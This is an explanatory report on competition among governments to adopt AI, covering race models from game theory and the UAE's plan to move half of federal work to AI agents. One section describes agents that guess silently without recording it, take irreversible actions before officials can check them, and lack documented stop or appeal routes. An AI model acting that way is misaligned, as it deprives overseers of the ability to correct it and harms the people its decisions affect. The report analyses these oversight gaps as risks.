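# International competition to adopt AI in government, and how to keep it safe

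## What governments compete for when they adopt AI

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to flag suspicious tax returns, answer questions about benefits, process permits and plan military operations. Some are now in an adoption race, a competition among states to use AI in government sooner or more widely than others. Careful adoption requires an agency to test the system, work out whom it could harm, train officials to check its decisions and give people a way to appeal. These safeguards take time, so a minister who wants to be first has a reason to cut them short. Whether ministers do so depends partly on the kind of AI and partly on what they expect to gain by moving early.

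### What government AI covers

*Governing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, examined 200 uses of AI across 11 functions of government. Public services, courts and civic participation had the most cases, while tax administration and policy evaluation had relatively few. Many of the systems used hand-written rules or older machine learning, and language models were less common. These counts are only a rough guide. Officials suggested in one chapter, *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*, that long-standing systems go unreported because people no longer think of them as AI.

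Some of these systems make predictions. A tax office might score each return by how closely it resembles past fraud, and an inspector then opens the highest-scoring returns. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) classes the county's tool as "glass-box" because auditors can see which variables raise a family's score.

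Other systems generate text, such as New York City's MyCity chatbot, which answered business owners' questions about local rules. It wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Rystrøm and colleagues attribute the failure to inadequate testing, saying the city relied on the general competence of outside companies' models and did too little to check them against its own law.

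Agentic AI carries out tasks of several steps and takes actions in other computer systems, with limited human direction. An agent that handles work permits might read the application, compare the passport and contract with government registers, write to the employer for a missing document, collect the fee, and issue or refuse the permit. The World Economic Forum (2026) lists permits, eligibility assessment and fraud detection among the processes that suit agents. In an early example, Estonia is upgrading its government chatbot, Bürokratt, to query public databases on a citizen's behalf.

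### Why an agent's errors are harder to catch and reverse

When an AI system produces a score or a draft, an official can still check it before it affects a citizen, but an agent may change a record before anyone looks. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, point out that many such changes are hard or impossible to undo, and that uncertainty builds up because each step depends on the one before. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, it completes a twenty-step case without a mistake only about 82 per cent of the time.

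An AI agent that lacks a piece of information often guesses and carries on without recording that it guessed. Suppose an agent that processes permits confuses two applicants with the same name, refuses one of them and notifies the employer. An official who later reopens the file will see a refusal that looks like any other. Even if the official corrects it, the employer may already have given the job to someone else.

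Testing before deployment helps less with AI agents than with simpler software. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) explains that nobody can list every sequence of actions available to a system designed to work without step-by-step instructions, so people have to supervise it while it runs. That is difficult when the agent works faster than they can follow, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that an emergency stop or a rollback may achieve nothing once an action is irreversible. Close supervision also reduces the savings that made the agent attractive. Speed and safeguards therefore conflict more directly for agents than for fraud scores.

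Public documentation offers little evidence that people can stop, correct or challenge what AI agents do. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 research papers, technical documents and governance sources on agents. Forty clearly described how the agent uses its tools, but only six clearly showed where a person or a rule could stop it. Two clearly showed how to repair a wrong action, and one clearly showed how an affected person could challenge an action. The sample was not representative, and operators may have controls they do not publish, but an unpublished appeal route is not much use to someone whose permit an agent has refused.

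One partial remedy is to block an agent's next step when it lacks information or authority. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested such checks across 144 scenarios. The checks stopped between 87.5 and 91 per cent of hazardous actions, and the agents remained usable in 75 to 92 per cent of the scenarios where they had authority to act. The checks therefore held up some legitimate work, and an agency that counts completed transactions will notice these delays well before it notices the errors it avoided.

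### Adopting AI and building it

Much public discussion of an "AI race" is about developing the most capable models. Few can compete to build these, because doing so requires advanced chips, large data centres and scarce researchers. A government can join the race to adopt AI by signing a procurement contract. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that the price of getting the same quality of answer from a model fell by a factor of more than 280 in the two years to late 2024. A small state with no leading AI company can therefore be among the first to run its ministries on AI.

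The two races also call for different safeguards. A developer can measure how well a model reasons or writes code, but only the agency adopting it can test whether it applies the country's immigration rules correctly to the country's own records. Slowing the development of new models would not make agencies do this testing, and governments could still deploy existing models recklessly.

### Three rewards for going first

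A first-mover reward is whatever a state gains by adopting early. How hard it pushes a government depends on what latecomers lose.

Military advantage gives governments the strongest incentive to adopt AI because it is relative. If AI lets one country's forces plan and react faster, its rival is worse off even though the rival's forces have not changed, and may not get the chance to catch up. Secrecy adds to the pressure because planners who cannot see how well an opponent's system works have reason to assume that it works well. The US military now treats deployment speed as a measure of success.

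States also compete for investment, reputation, skilled workers and influence over technical standards. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal symposium on the spread of free markets and democracy, observe that governments copy a competitor's policy if it improves conditions for business, or if investors merely believe it does. By the same logic, a government can gain some of these benefits by announcing an AI system before it works. When the United Arab Emirates introduced AI screening of work-permit applicants, officials said it would help the country compete for talent (Khaleej Times, *UAE to use AI, robotics to screen work permit applicants from May*, 2026).

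A state does not need to be first to benefit from the lower costs and better services that AI can bring. The Emirati labour ministry says that an AI system for checking work-permit documents cut review time from about ten minutes to less than one (Gulf News, *UAE labour market*). If the figure is right, applicants benefit regardless of what any other country has done. A government that waits may even do better, because it can buy cheaper software and learn from others' mistakes. However, the OECD warns that governments which do not build up their own AI capacity soon may struggle ever to catch up. That is plausible for staff skills and good data, which take years to develop, but much less so for software.

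Most programmes pursue several of these rewards at once, and better service is the easiest to defend in public. The timetable is often better evidence of a government's motives than the stated aim. For example, if a system must go live before a neighbouring country's does, a wish for shorter queues does not explain the deadline.

### How one government's choice affects another's

Political scientists call it policy diffusion when governments' choices depend systematically on what other governments have already chosen. Simmons and colleagues distinguish four routes by which this happens, and they call imitation "emulation" and pressure "coercion". The table lists the four routes and the evidence each would leave.

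| Route | Why one government follows another | Evidence it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | The other state's policy may draw away investment, workers or customers | The government reacts most to its direct economic rivals, and soon after they move |
| Learning | The other state's results change officials' beliefs about what works | Adoption follows good results elsewhere and slows after bad ones |
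| Imitation | Officials want their state to resemble an admired one, or to have what modern states are expected to have | Adoption comes without evidence of results, sometimes without the means to carry the policy out |
| Pressure | A stronger state or an international body attaches rewards or penalties | An identifiable actor promotes the policy, and the states most dependent on it adopt |

*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) distinguishes learning, in which officials look at a policy and its consequences, from imitation, in which they look at the government that adopted it. The study examined smoking restrictions in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000 and found signs that policies spread through learning, imitation, economic competition and coercion. The effect of imitation faded fastest. Larger cities learned more from earlier adopters and relied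 less on copying. If states resemble cities in this respect, which is far from certain, small administrations with few technical staff are the most likely to copy an AI programme without asking how it went.

Learning can also go wrong when governments weigh evidence selectively. Lee and Strang, writing in the same symposium as Simmons and colleagues, studied cuts in public employment and found that governments acted on evidence that smaller public sectors helped the economy but heavily discounted evidence that larger ones did. Governments could easily develop a similar bias about AI, because a ministry can readily publish the minutes it saved per application, while counting wrongful refusals takes effort and brings no credit.

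Research on other policies gives little support to the idea that competition must weaken safeguards everywhere. *Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research* (Gilardi, 2016) concludes that the evidence on taxes, benefits and standards is overwhelmingly against a uniform race to the bottom. Competition sometimes strengthens rules, as when California's strict environmental rules spread to other states because companies wanted access to its market. A government could in principle compete on how trustworthy its AI is, but outsiders can see a launch date much more easily than the quality of an appeals process.

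### Similar programmes do not prove a race

If thirty governments announce AI agents in the same year, they may be racing, or they may be responding separately to the same circumstances. Simmons and colleagues say a researcher must rule out the second explanation first. Falling prices reach every finance ministry at about the same time. Courts in many countries have growing backlogs and tight budgets, and the OECD suggests that this pressure helps to explain why AI is so common in the justice system. Suppliers also promote similar ideas across borders. Amin (2026), in *The rise of artificial intelligence native government*, a newspaper column by a Dell Technologies executive, describes AI as part of the operating model of government across Central and Eastern Europe, the Middle East, Türkiye and Africa. Sales campaigns across so many countries could produce similar programmes even where officials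 paid no attention to what other governments were doing.

Geographic proximity doesn't show that governments are competing either. Gilardi cites a review of more than 100 diffusion studies in which researchers had used it as a sign of learning, imitation and competition alike. Better evidence of a race would be a government that brings its deadline forward after a rival's announcement, or internal papers that cite the rival to justify the date. Speeches about winning are weaker evidence, because ministers also mention foreign competitors when arguing for money from their own treasuries.

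### The costs of haste and the costs of delay

An agency that adopts AI hastily can refuse benefits to people who qualify, or treat some groups worse because its data record past discrimination. Delay also harms people, such as applicants who wait months for permits and litigants whose cases sit in a backlog, though they are harder to identify. The OECD cites an estimate by the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, that AI could automate 84 per cent of repetitive public-service transactions in the United Kingdom and save 1,200 person-years of work annually. It also finds that government AI projects often stay in the pilot phase, partly because officials avoid risk. Excessive caution may therefore be more common than recklessness in many administrations.

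Delay usually does a little harm to many people, and the harm ends when the system arrives. An error in a benefits or immigration system can do serious harm to a few people, who may never recover what they lost. This is a reason to move quickly only where mistakes are easy to correct. The OECD similarly advises starting with uses that promise high benefits at low risk, but it adds that most governments have no process for measuring either benefits or harms, which makes those uses hard to identify.

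### From rivalry to harm

The case against the adoption race is a chain of three claims. The first is that rivalry between states leads governments to set speed targets, which are deadlines, quotas or performance measures that reward officials for deploying AI quickly or widely. The United Arab Emirates' plan to move half of federal operations to AI within two years is a prominent example. The second is that speed targets lead officials to weaken safeguards, and the third is that weak safeguards lead to harm that stronger ones would have prevented.

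Any of these links may fail. A government may set a deadline for purely domestic reasons, such as a budget shortfall, and an international agreement to slow down would then change nothing. An agency can meet its deadline without weakening safeguards by hiring more testers or automating its lowest-risk tasks first. The link from weak safeguards to harm is the hardest to establish because human officials also lose files and misread rules, so a count of an AI agent's mistakes means little without the error rate of the people who previously did the work.

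## A model of racing and safety, applied to governments that use AI

Rivalry can give officials a reason to weaken safeguards, depending on what they gain by being first and what they lose when a system fails. Game theory makes that comparison exact. The existing models describe companies or states racing to build dangerous technology, so they need some changes before they apply to a ministry buying software.

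### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

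Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, which is then roughly its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as

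s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader chooses as much safety as it can without tempting the follower to overtake. That level is D/e when the lead, D, is smaller than the enmity, e, and complete safety otherwise. With a lead of 0.2, the safety level is 0.4 at e = 0.5 but only 0.2 at e = 1, so doubling the enmity raises the chance of disaster from 60 to 80 per cent. Two evenly matched rivals take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, which holds for any number of teams if D is the gap between the top two.

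They also calculate the chance of disaster before anyone knows how large that gap will be. The table gives the results of their formulas for maximum enmity, with each team's capability drawn at random between 0 and 2.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
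| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger because a close second is more likely. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. Ignorance is always safest in this model, but either private or public knowledge can be the safer of the other two. Public knowledge, where every team knows every team's capability, can be safer when enmity is low.

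All this assumes that the state with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which a higher score only improves the odds of winning. A parameter m, called decisiveness, sets by how much. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55 per cent of the time at m = 1 and 88 per cent at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety level returns to D/e.

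More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting safety improves a state's odds of winning by more. Whether openness helps also depends on how decisive the race is. In a very decisive race, two states that can see they are close both cut safety drastically. In a less decisive race, openness is safer than secrecy because a state that can see it is far behind has little reason to cut safety.

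Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of false information with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated the size of their arsenal, and the United States responded by building missiles faster. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. One episode is not enough to test a model, but a government that exaggerates its AI programme to impress investors could provoke its rivals in the same way.

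### What changes when governments adopt AI

An adoption race has no single winner. If one country's tax office starts using AI successfully, its neighbour's can do so a year later and lose little. Enmity (e) is therefore low for most public services, and at e = 0.05 a lead of only 0.05 is enough for the leader to choose complete safety. Enmity is much higher between military rivals. Competition for investment and publicity falls in between, because only one government can announce a world first but several can attract companies. The original model therefore gives little reason to expect a dangerous race over ordinary services unless something else makes being first valuable.

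The harm also falls on different people. In both models a disaster hurts all competitors equally, whereas a wrongly refused benefit hurts a resident of the state that refused it. A government that tests its system therefore protects its own citizens even if no other government tests. AI developers are in a worse position. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an illustrative scenario in which three racing companies get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, while a common rule would stretch it to 69 months. One company's restraint achieves much less than the common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. Military AI is more like this case than like a benefits system, since a false warning of attack could start a war that harms both sides.

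The people who choose when to launch a system are seldom the ones harmed if it is faulty. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) finds that companies adopt a new technology inefficiently when they do not bear all the damage it does to society. Ministers are in a similar position, since one who enjoys the publicity of a launch may have left office by the time a court rules on the system's refusals.

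Governments that adopt AI late can learn from the mistakes of earlier adopters, so each government may want another to go first, and too few would then adopt early. But *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* shows that adoption can follow much the same pattern whether governments learn from each other or only from their own experience. A late wave of adoption therefore doesn't prove that anyone studied the early failures.

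Economists disagree about how cautiously to adopt AI when society learns about its risks over time. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should be gradual. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, finds that the best pace depends on how regulators learn. If they discover harms mainly by seeing AI in use, faster adoption reveals those harms sooner. In government, each argument applies to some errors. An agency can find out before launch whether a system misapplies the rules to old cases, but it may learn only afterwards how applicants and staff respond to it.

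### Rush or test: an illustration

A simple example with invented numbers shows how these differences affect the incentive to race. Two governments each decide whether to rush an AI system into use or test it first. Being first alone gives the decision-makers a reward worth P, which could be publicity, investment or military advantage. A tie is worth P/2 and coming last is worth 0. Expected harm to citizens is 3 if the government rushes and 1 if it tests, in the same units as P. A share h of that harm reaches the decision-makers through courts, elections or the press.

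| This government | Its rival | Payoff to this government's decision-makers | If P = 2 and h = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushes | Rushes | P/2 − 3h | 0.25 |
| Tests | Rushes | −h | −0.25 |
| Rushes | Tests | P − 3h | 1.25 |
| Tests | Tests | P/2 − h | 0.75 |

Rushing turns a defeat into a tie if the rival also rushes, and a tie into a victory if the rival tests. In both cases the decision-makers gain P/2 and bear an extra 2h in harm, so rushing is the better choice whenever h is below P/4. With P = 2, both governments rush if less than half of the harm reaches the decision-makers.

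Yet both governments would do better if both tested. They tie whether both test or neither does, but testing saves each set of decision-makers 2h, a gain for any positive h. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When neither government tests, citizens lose much more than ministers do, since the citizens' expected harm triples.

If h is above P/4, testing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the race no longer threatens safety. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern for two AI companies that share the risk of a disaster. Under certain conditions, a low risk keeps them racing forever, and a high enough risk rules this out even without government intervention. Among governments, the rush may therefore last longest when the harms are serious for the people affected but too scattered to make a minister lose the job.

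The example leaves out how citizens benefit from an earlier launch. If rushing clears a backlog and saves them more than 2 units of harm, it is the right choice for them as well. The example also assumes that a government that tests always loses to one that rushes, and relaxing this assumption leads to one of the remedies.

### Four ways to change the choice

One remedy is to raise h by making decision-makers more accountable. Published error rates, compensation paid from the ministry's own budget, and a press with access to records would all make them feel more of the harm they cause, provided they are still in office. But h cannot exceed 1, so decision-makers will rush whenever P is above 4, even if they feel all of the harm. Accountability is therefore a weaker remedy for military AI, where falling behind a rival may seem worse than almost any accident.

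Lowering P also leads governments to test, and with h at 0.25, both do so once P falls below 1. In Gan's scenario for AI companies, removing the contest for first place, before any other change, closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule. The figure falls to 69 per cent if the danger at full speed is lower. A government can stop adding its own rewards for an early launch, such as bonuses for officials who meet a speed target, though it cannot prevent investors or foreign newspapers from rewarding one.

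A careful government gives up less when testing is quicker. If a government that tests still has a probability q of tying with a rival that rushes, the threshold for h falls from P/4 to (1 − q)P/4. With P = 2 and q = 0.6, it drops from 0.5 to 0.2, so both governments test at h = 0.25 even though the prize and the accountability are unchanged. Agencies can also save time by testing some systems less than others. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether a system can go straight into use or needs a restricted trial, and then use the trial's results to release or withdraw it.

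Buying safer software is not an equivalent remedy, and it can increase harm. When P = 2 and h = 0.6, both governments test and expected harm is 1. If safer software reduces the harm from rushing from 3 to 2, decision-makers who rush bear only an extra 0.6 of harm and still gain 1, so both governments rush and expected harm rises to 2. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, call this risk compensation. In their model of two rival states, a safety improvement can increase total risk by encouraging the states to deploy more dangerous versions of a technology. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements reduce risk.

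The governments could also agree to test. Each would then be tempted to break the agreement, because doing so would raise its payoff from 0.75 to 1.25 at P = 2 and h = 0.25. If they face the same choice every year, and each would respond to a breach by rushing from then on, a government that breaks the agreement gains 0.5 once and loses 0.5 in every later year. It does at least as well by keeping the agreement if it values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. If h is only 0.05, it must value next year's payoff at least nine-tenths as much. The least accountable governments are therefore the hardest to hold to an agreement, and they are also the most likely to rush without one.

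Rivals must also be able to see a breach. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a time, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Governments can easily hide skipped tests, even though the launch of a service is public. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a different bargain, in which a state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in exchange. This bargain can sometimes hold without outside enforcement. For public services, an experienced government might offer its test results and error reports to latecomers that promise to test.

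### Why hasty expansion is hard to undo

The calculation about repeated agreements assumed that governments can choose afresh each year. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, gives reasons to doubt this. In Peterson's formal model, a state begins with safeguards that come from statutes, staffing and long-term investment. Pressure to cut costs and delays then leads it to expand its use of AI, and later a new government inherits the result. The model does not include rivalry between states, but an adoption race would add to the pressure.

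As competitive pressure grows, the state uses AI for more decisions without strengthening its safeguards. Protection can fall behind even if no minister weakens it, because software can spread quickly, while an independent reviewer needs legal authority, staff and a budget.

Expansion also forces agencies to standardise. If officials can review 1,000 uncertain cases a month and the system refers 10 per cent of its cases to them, the system can handle 10,000 cases. To handle 50,000 with the same staff, it can refer only 2 per cent. For the rest, the agency must write fixed rules that determine which cases pass and which get a closer look.

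These rules make open lawbreaking easier to detect, but officials can learn to get around them. Peterson imagines a government that wants to use a regulator against its political opponents. In a traditional agency, it must persuade many officials, any of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist. If AI checks decisions instead, the government can redraft a decision until it passes and then reuse the wording that worked, while every step looks lawful.

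In the simplest version of the model, the chance that a hostile government finds at least one such abuse is 1 − exp(−(b + kxz)). Here x is the share of decisions that go through AI-assisted review, z is the degree of standardisation, k is larger when safeguards are weaker, and b is the vulnerability that exists without AI. With invented values of b = 0.1 and k = 1, the chance is 30 per cent when x and z are both 0.5 and 67 per cent when both are 1. Early standardisation can still reduce the overall danger because it deters blatant abuse, but once most of that benefit has been achieved, further standardisation can increase the danger.

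Peterson does not recommend abandoning records or audits, since good records help outsiders detect abuse. But predictable pass marks make abuse easier for insiders, so reforms should strengthen the records without making the pass marks easier to learn. Agencies can limit how many drafts political leaders may submit for checking, separate the people who evaluate decisions from those who carry them out, and reverse bad decisions quickly. The argument is theoretical, and it weakens if standard rules also settle the legal ambiguities that a hostile government would exploit. Still, it identifies a harm from haste that would not show up in a count of wrongly refused permits.

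When the pressure eases, a later government may repair only some of the procedures it inherited, because they become more expensive to rebuild as they spread. Gans's case for learning through use is therefore stronger when adoption is reversible. An agency can end a pilot in one office if it goes badly. If it discovers a serious fault after moving every office to the new system and letting its experienced caseworkers go, it may have nobody to take over the work.

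## The United Arab Emirates: half of federal operations on AI agents in two years

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) gave its ministries two years to move half of their work to AI agents. The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, and the target covers only the federal government, whose responsibilities include passports, residence permits and labour rules. Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, has its own programme.

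Most public evidence about the federal programme comes from the state news agency WAM, Dubai's government media office, or newspaper reports of ministers' speeches. These sources are good evidence of what the government has promised but weaker evidence of progress, because a ministry has little reason to announce that an agent failed.

### From the April target to the November strategy

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced the target after a Cabinet meeting. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, he said that half of government sectors and services would move to agents "for autonomous execution and decision-making", and that no government had yet deployed them so widely. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a vice president and chair of the Presidential Court, oversees the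 project, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, runs it.

In May the Cabinet told every minister to lead a team to carry out the change. It also approved a first list of services to convert and a plan to train 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits (Dubai Media Office, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*).

The government launched its first four agents the same month, at a retreat for more than 400 ministers and officials. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes one agent that supports purchasing staff, one that helps to verify data and review taxes, a "customer happiness" agent that finds information for the employees who answer the public, and one that manages IT services and helps technicians fix faults. These agents mostly assist employees, and the descriptions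 don't mention any agent making a decision about a resident on its own.

The summer work programme began in June, when the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs called in 50 federal ministries and agencies. Each had to choose one service or operation and launch it with agents within 90 days (Zawya, *UAE Government holds agentic AI workshop with participation of 50 federal entities*). In August the project's national committee gave 43 entities a common operating framework and a guide to terms (Al Bayan, in Arabic, *إطلاق نظام عمل ودليل «الذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد» في الحكومة*). The committee also started to bring agents into policymaking and forecasting under the principle "human leads, AI enables", in seven areas that include global competitiveness (Middle East AI News, *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project*, 2026).

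In September the Cabinet adopted the Cabinet AI Advisor, a system of 32 specialised AI advisers, for its own meetings. The advisers analyse proposed policies and laws, estimate their financial, economic, social and environmental effects, compare them with practice abroad and make recommendations. They also follow up on decisions around the clock. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* lists an approved set of sources, confidentiality and the country's cybersecurity standards as safeguards. The Cabinet also approved a related system of agents to help issue its decisions quickly and without interruption.

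Ministers still make the decisions, so a bad recommendation should be easier to catch than an agent's wrong refusal of a permit. But if the same advisers assess a policy beforehand and track it afterwards, ministers may have no independent view of its likely effects or its results. Peterson's warning about officials redrafting a decision until it passes an automated check could also apply here if ministries are allowed to test their proposals on the advisers first. The announcement leaves open whether they are.

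On 23 November ministers demonstrated Mira, an AI assistant for the public. Mira is supposed to renew a passport, take the fee and track the application until it is complete, whereas an ordinary government chatbot explains how to renew one. In one demonstration, it guided a worker in Tagalog, according to The National's *UAE unveils government AI assistant called Mira to boost public services* (2026). The first services open in March 2027, and officials want every government service on Mira before the end of that year.

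Two days later, seven months into the 24-month programme, the Cabinet approved a full strategy for it. The Cabinet also approved FedAI, a shared platform on which federal entities will build and run their agents. The strategy repeats the 50 per cent and 80,000-employee targets and adds others (WAM, 2026). Government operations and the drafting of strategies should take at least 50 per cent less time, the "quality and accuracy" of the government's output should improve by 90 per cent, and at least 90 per cent of agentic systems should run on secure government infrastructure.

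### How the programme rewards speed

In April Sheikh Mohammed said the government would judge ministers, directors general and whole entities over the two years on their ability to adopt the change, "their speed in implementing the new standards", their understanding of the new technology and their mastery of AI tools. He did not mention wrongful refusals, successful complaints or the quality of testing. These criteria raise P, the reward for being first in the model of two governments that choose whether to rush or test. The government could lower P again on its own.

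The government has since added more rewards. In June the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court each pledged to convert 75 per cent of their work to AI agents, and each created a "Top 3 AI Agents Award" for its staff. WAM's *New government work model strategic directive to realise leadership's vision* (2026) reports that the ministry's award is for agents with "measurable impact". Al Gergawi and Sheikh Mansour, who are in charge of the programme, head these two bodies, so a minister who aims for only 50 per cent knows that the people judging the result have promised more. Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment* calls the 90-day exercise effectively a competition across the federal government.

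Officials at the June workshop discussed criteria for choosing which operations to automate, including how often an operation takes place, how many people it serves, how well the entity has documented it, whether the data are up to date, and the likely effect on quality, cost and satisfaction. The criteria Zawya lists do not include the harm an agent could do by making a mistake. They offer some protection, because clear procedures and current data make mistakes less likely. But they would still rank a well-documented service with a million users above one with a thousand, even if a mistake in the larger service could lead to people losing their right to stay in the country.

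Sheikh Mohammed later gave ministers a reason to be careful. At Mira's launch, he told government employees that the true measure of success was people's satisfaction and quality of life, according to WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid witnesses launch of new UAE Government services model* (2026). A disastrous launch would lower satisfaction, but an average can hide serious errors. If an agent wrongly refused one applicant in a hundred and all of those applicants were dissatisfied, the satisfaction rate would fall by at most one percentage point.

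Ministers say openly that they want the UAE to lead, but the public record doesn't show that they set or moved the deadline because of what a particular rival did. Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, told the May retreat that early adopters would lead international indexes of governance and competitiveness, while governments that fell behind risked a widening gap in capability. In November Sheikh Mohammed said the country would "settle for nothing less than first place". Rivalry may not be the only reason for the deadline, though. Ministers also want lower costs, and the UAE has reorganised its services around new technology several times before, with electronic services in 2001 and "Smart Government" in 2013.

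### What half of the government means

Officials have described the target in several ways. In April it was half of "sectors, services, and operations", while the Cabinet's November version covers operations, services and procedures. None of these means half of all decisions, and how much the target requires depends heavily on which unit is counted.

Suppose an agency offers ten services and one of them accounts for 90 per cent of its transactions. The agency could convert its five least-used services and report that it had reached 50 per cent, although agents would handle under 10 per cent of its transactions. If it converted only the busiest service, agents would handle 90 per cent of transactions, but the agency would have converted just 10 per cent of its services. The same ambiguity applies to the federal government, which had 1,633 digital services in 2025 that handled more than 308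 million transactions.

It is also unclear how much an agent must do for a service to count. The April announcement was about autonomous decisions. By November the target was a transition to "models supported by Agentic AI", which could include services where an official decides every case with an agent's help. The official Arabic name for agentic AI means something closer to "assistive AI", so part of the difference may come from translation. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of the lender Reem Finance, considers 50 per cent achievable if it means AI-assisted services, especially simple ones with many users. He told Computer Weekly, in *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, that questions of trust and accountability still limit full autonomy in complex areas.

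Under a loose definition of agentic AI, an entity short of time could meet the deadline by relabelling software it already uses, which would mislead the public but harm no applicant. The August guide could prevent this. Al Bayan reports that it gives entities common definitions of generative AI, agentic AI and systems of several agents, and criteria for classifying their own systems. Outsiders would need those criteria, and a list of the systems that met them, to check a claim of 50 per cent.

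Al Olama has given the only detailed explanation of the 50 per cent figure. He said that officials mapped all government services and found that about 70 per cent had "some sort of tolerance" for AI, while for the other 30 per cent the risk of a mistake was too high. Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI 'control tower' as agents set to run government services* quotes him as saying that the government is "not even looking at" that 30 per cent. If so, to reach half of all services it must convert about five of every seven that it considers suitable, which leaves limited room to postpone difficult cases.

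The order of events raises doubt about this explanation. In September the council of ministers responsible for AI was still discussing the first phase of the project, in which officials had surveyed and assessed services and set priorities, according to WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026). Unless there was a rougher survey before April, the government chose its target before it knew how many services could safely meet it. The pledges of 75 per cent also exceed the 70 per cent that Al Olama considers suitable across the government. They may still be reasonable for central offices that mostly do internal work, but the two bodies have published no assessment that would show whether they are.

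The people responsible for meeting the target also measure progress towards it. Under the May framework, each minister leads a team that sets targets and chooses the indicators for judging the change. Al Gergawi's national committee coordinates the work and Sheikh Mansour's council reviews it. The official announcements do not name an outside body to check the count.

The November targets are even harder to interpret because the announcement gives no baselines. A 50 per cent cut in time could mean that an official spends five minutes on a file instead of ten, or that an applicant waits five days instead of ten. If files spend most of their time in a queue, an agency can halve the official's time without halving the applicant's wait.

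The 90 per cent target for quality and accuracy may be impossible as worded. A service that already gets 95 per cent of cases right cannot become 90 per cent more accurate, because its accuracy would have to exceed 100 per cent. If the target means 90 per cent fewer errors, the service would have to get 99.5 per cent of cases right, which would be a great achievement. If it means 90 per cent accuracy, the service already exceeds the target and could become slightly less accurate and still meet it.

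### What the safeguards cover

In the April announcement, the government promised to introduce agents in phases and to assess their performance and impact continuously before a wider rollout. On the same day, the Cabinet approved a guide that encourages feasibility studies and pilots for digital projects. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs plans a similar sequence for its own work, starting with assessment and training, then pilots, then full use. A phased rollout is a safeguard if a bad pilot can delay the next phase. The announcements don't specify what error rate would cause a delay, and a minister with an April 2028 deadline has a reason to set that threshold high.

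Al Olama set a firmer limit in October, saying that agents must not make decisions that affect human life or livelihood. He called this a "red line", and WAM's *The currency of the future is trust* (2026) confirms the wording. He also said the government had more tolerance for autonomous decisions in low-risk services, such as some document renewals. But Mira's first services include work permits and residence permits, on which many foreign workers' jobs and homes depend. Renewing a residence permit is a document renewal, yet losing the permit can end a person's livelihood.

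The two positions are compatible if agents may prepare or approve a renewal and only an official may refuse one. A wrong approval can also do harm, but it rarely ruins the applicant. Al Olama compared the proposed permissions for agents to the "maker and checker" controls in banks, where one employee prepares a payment and another approves it. Until the government publishes which decisions need a human checker, outsiders cannot tell how Mira's permit services fit with the red line.

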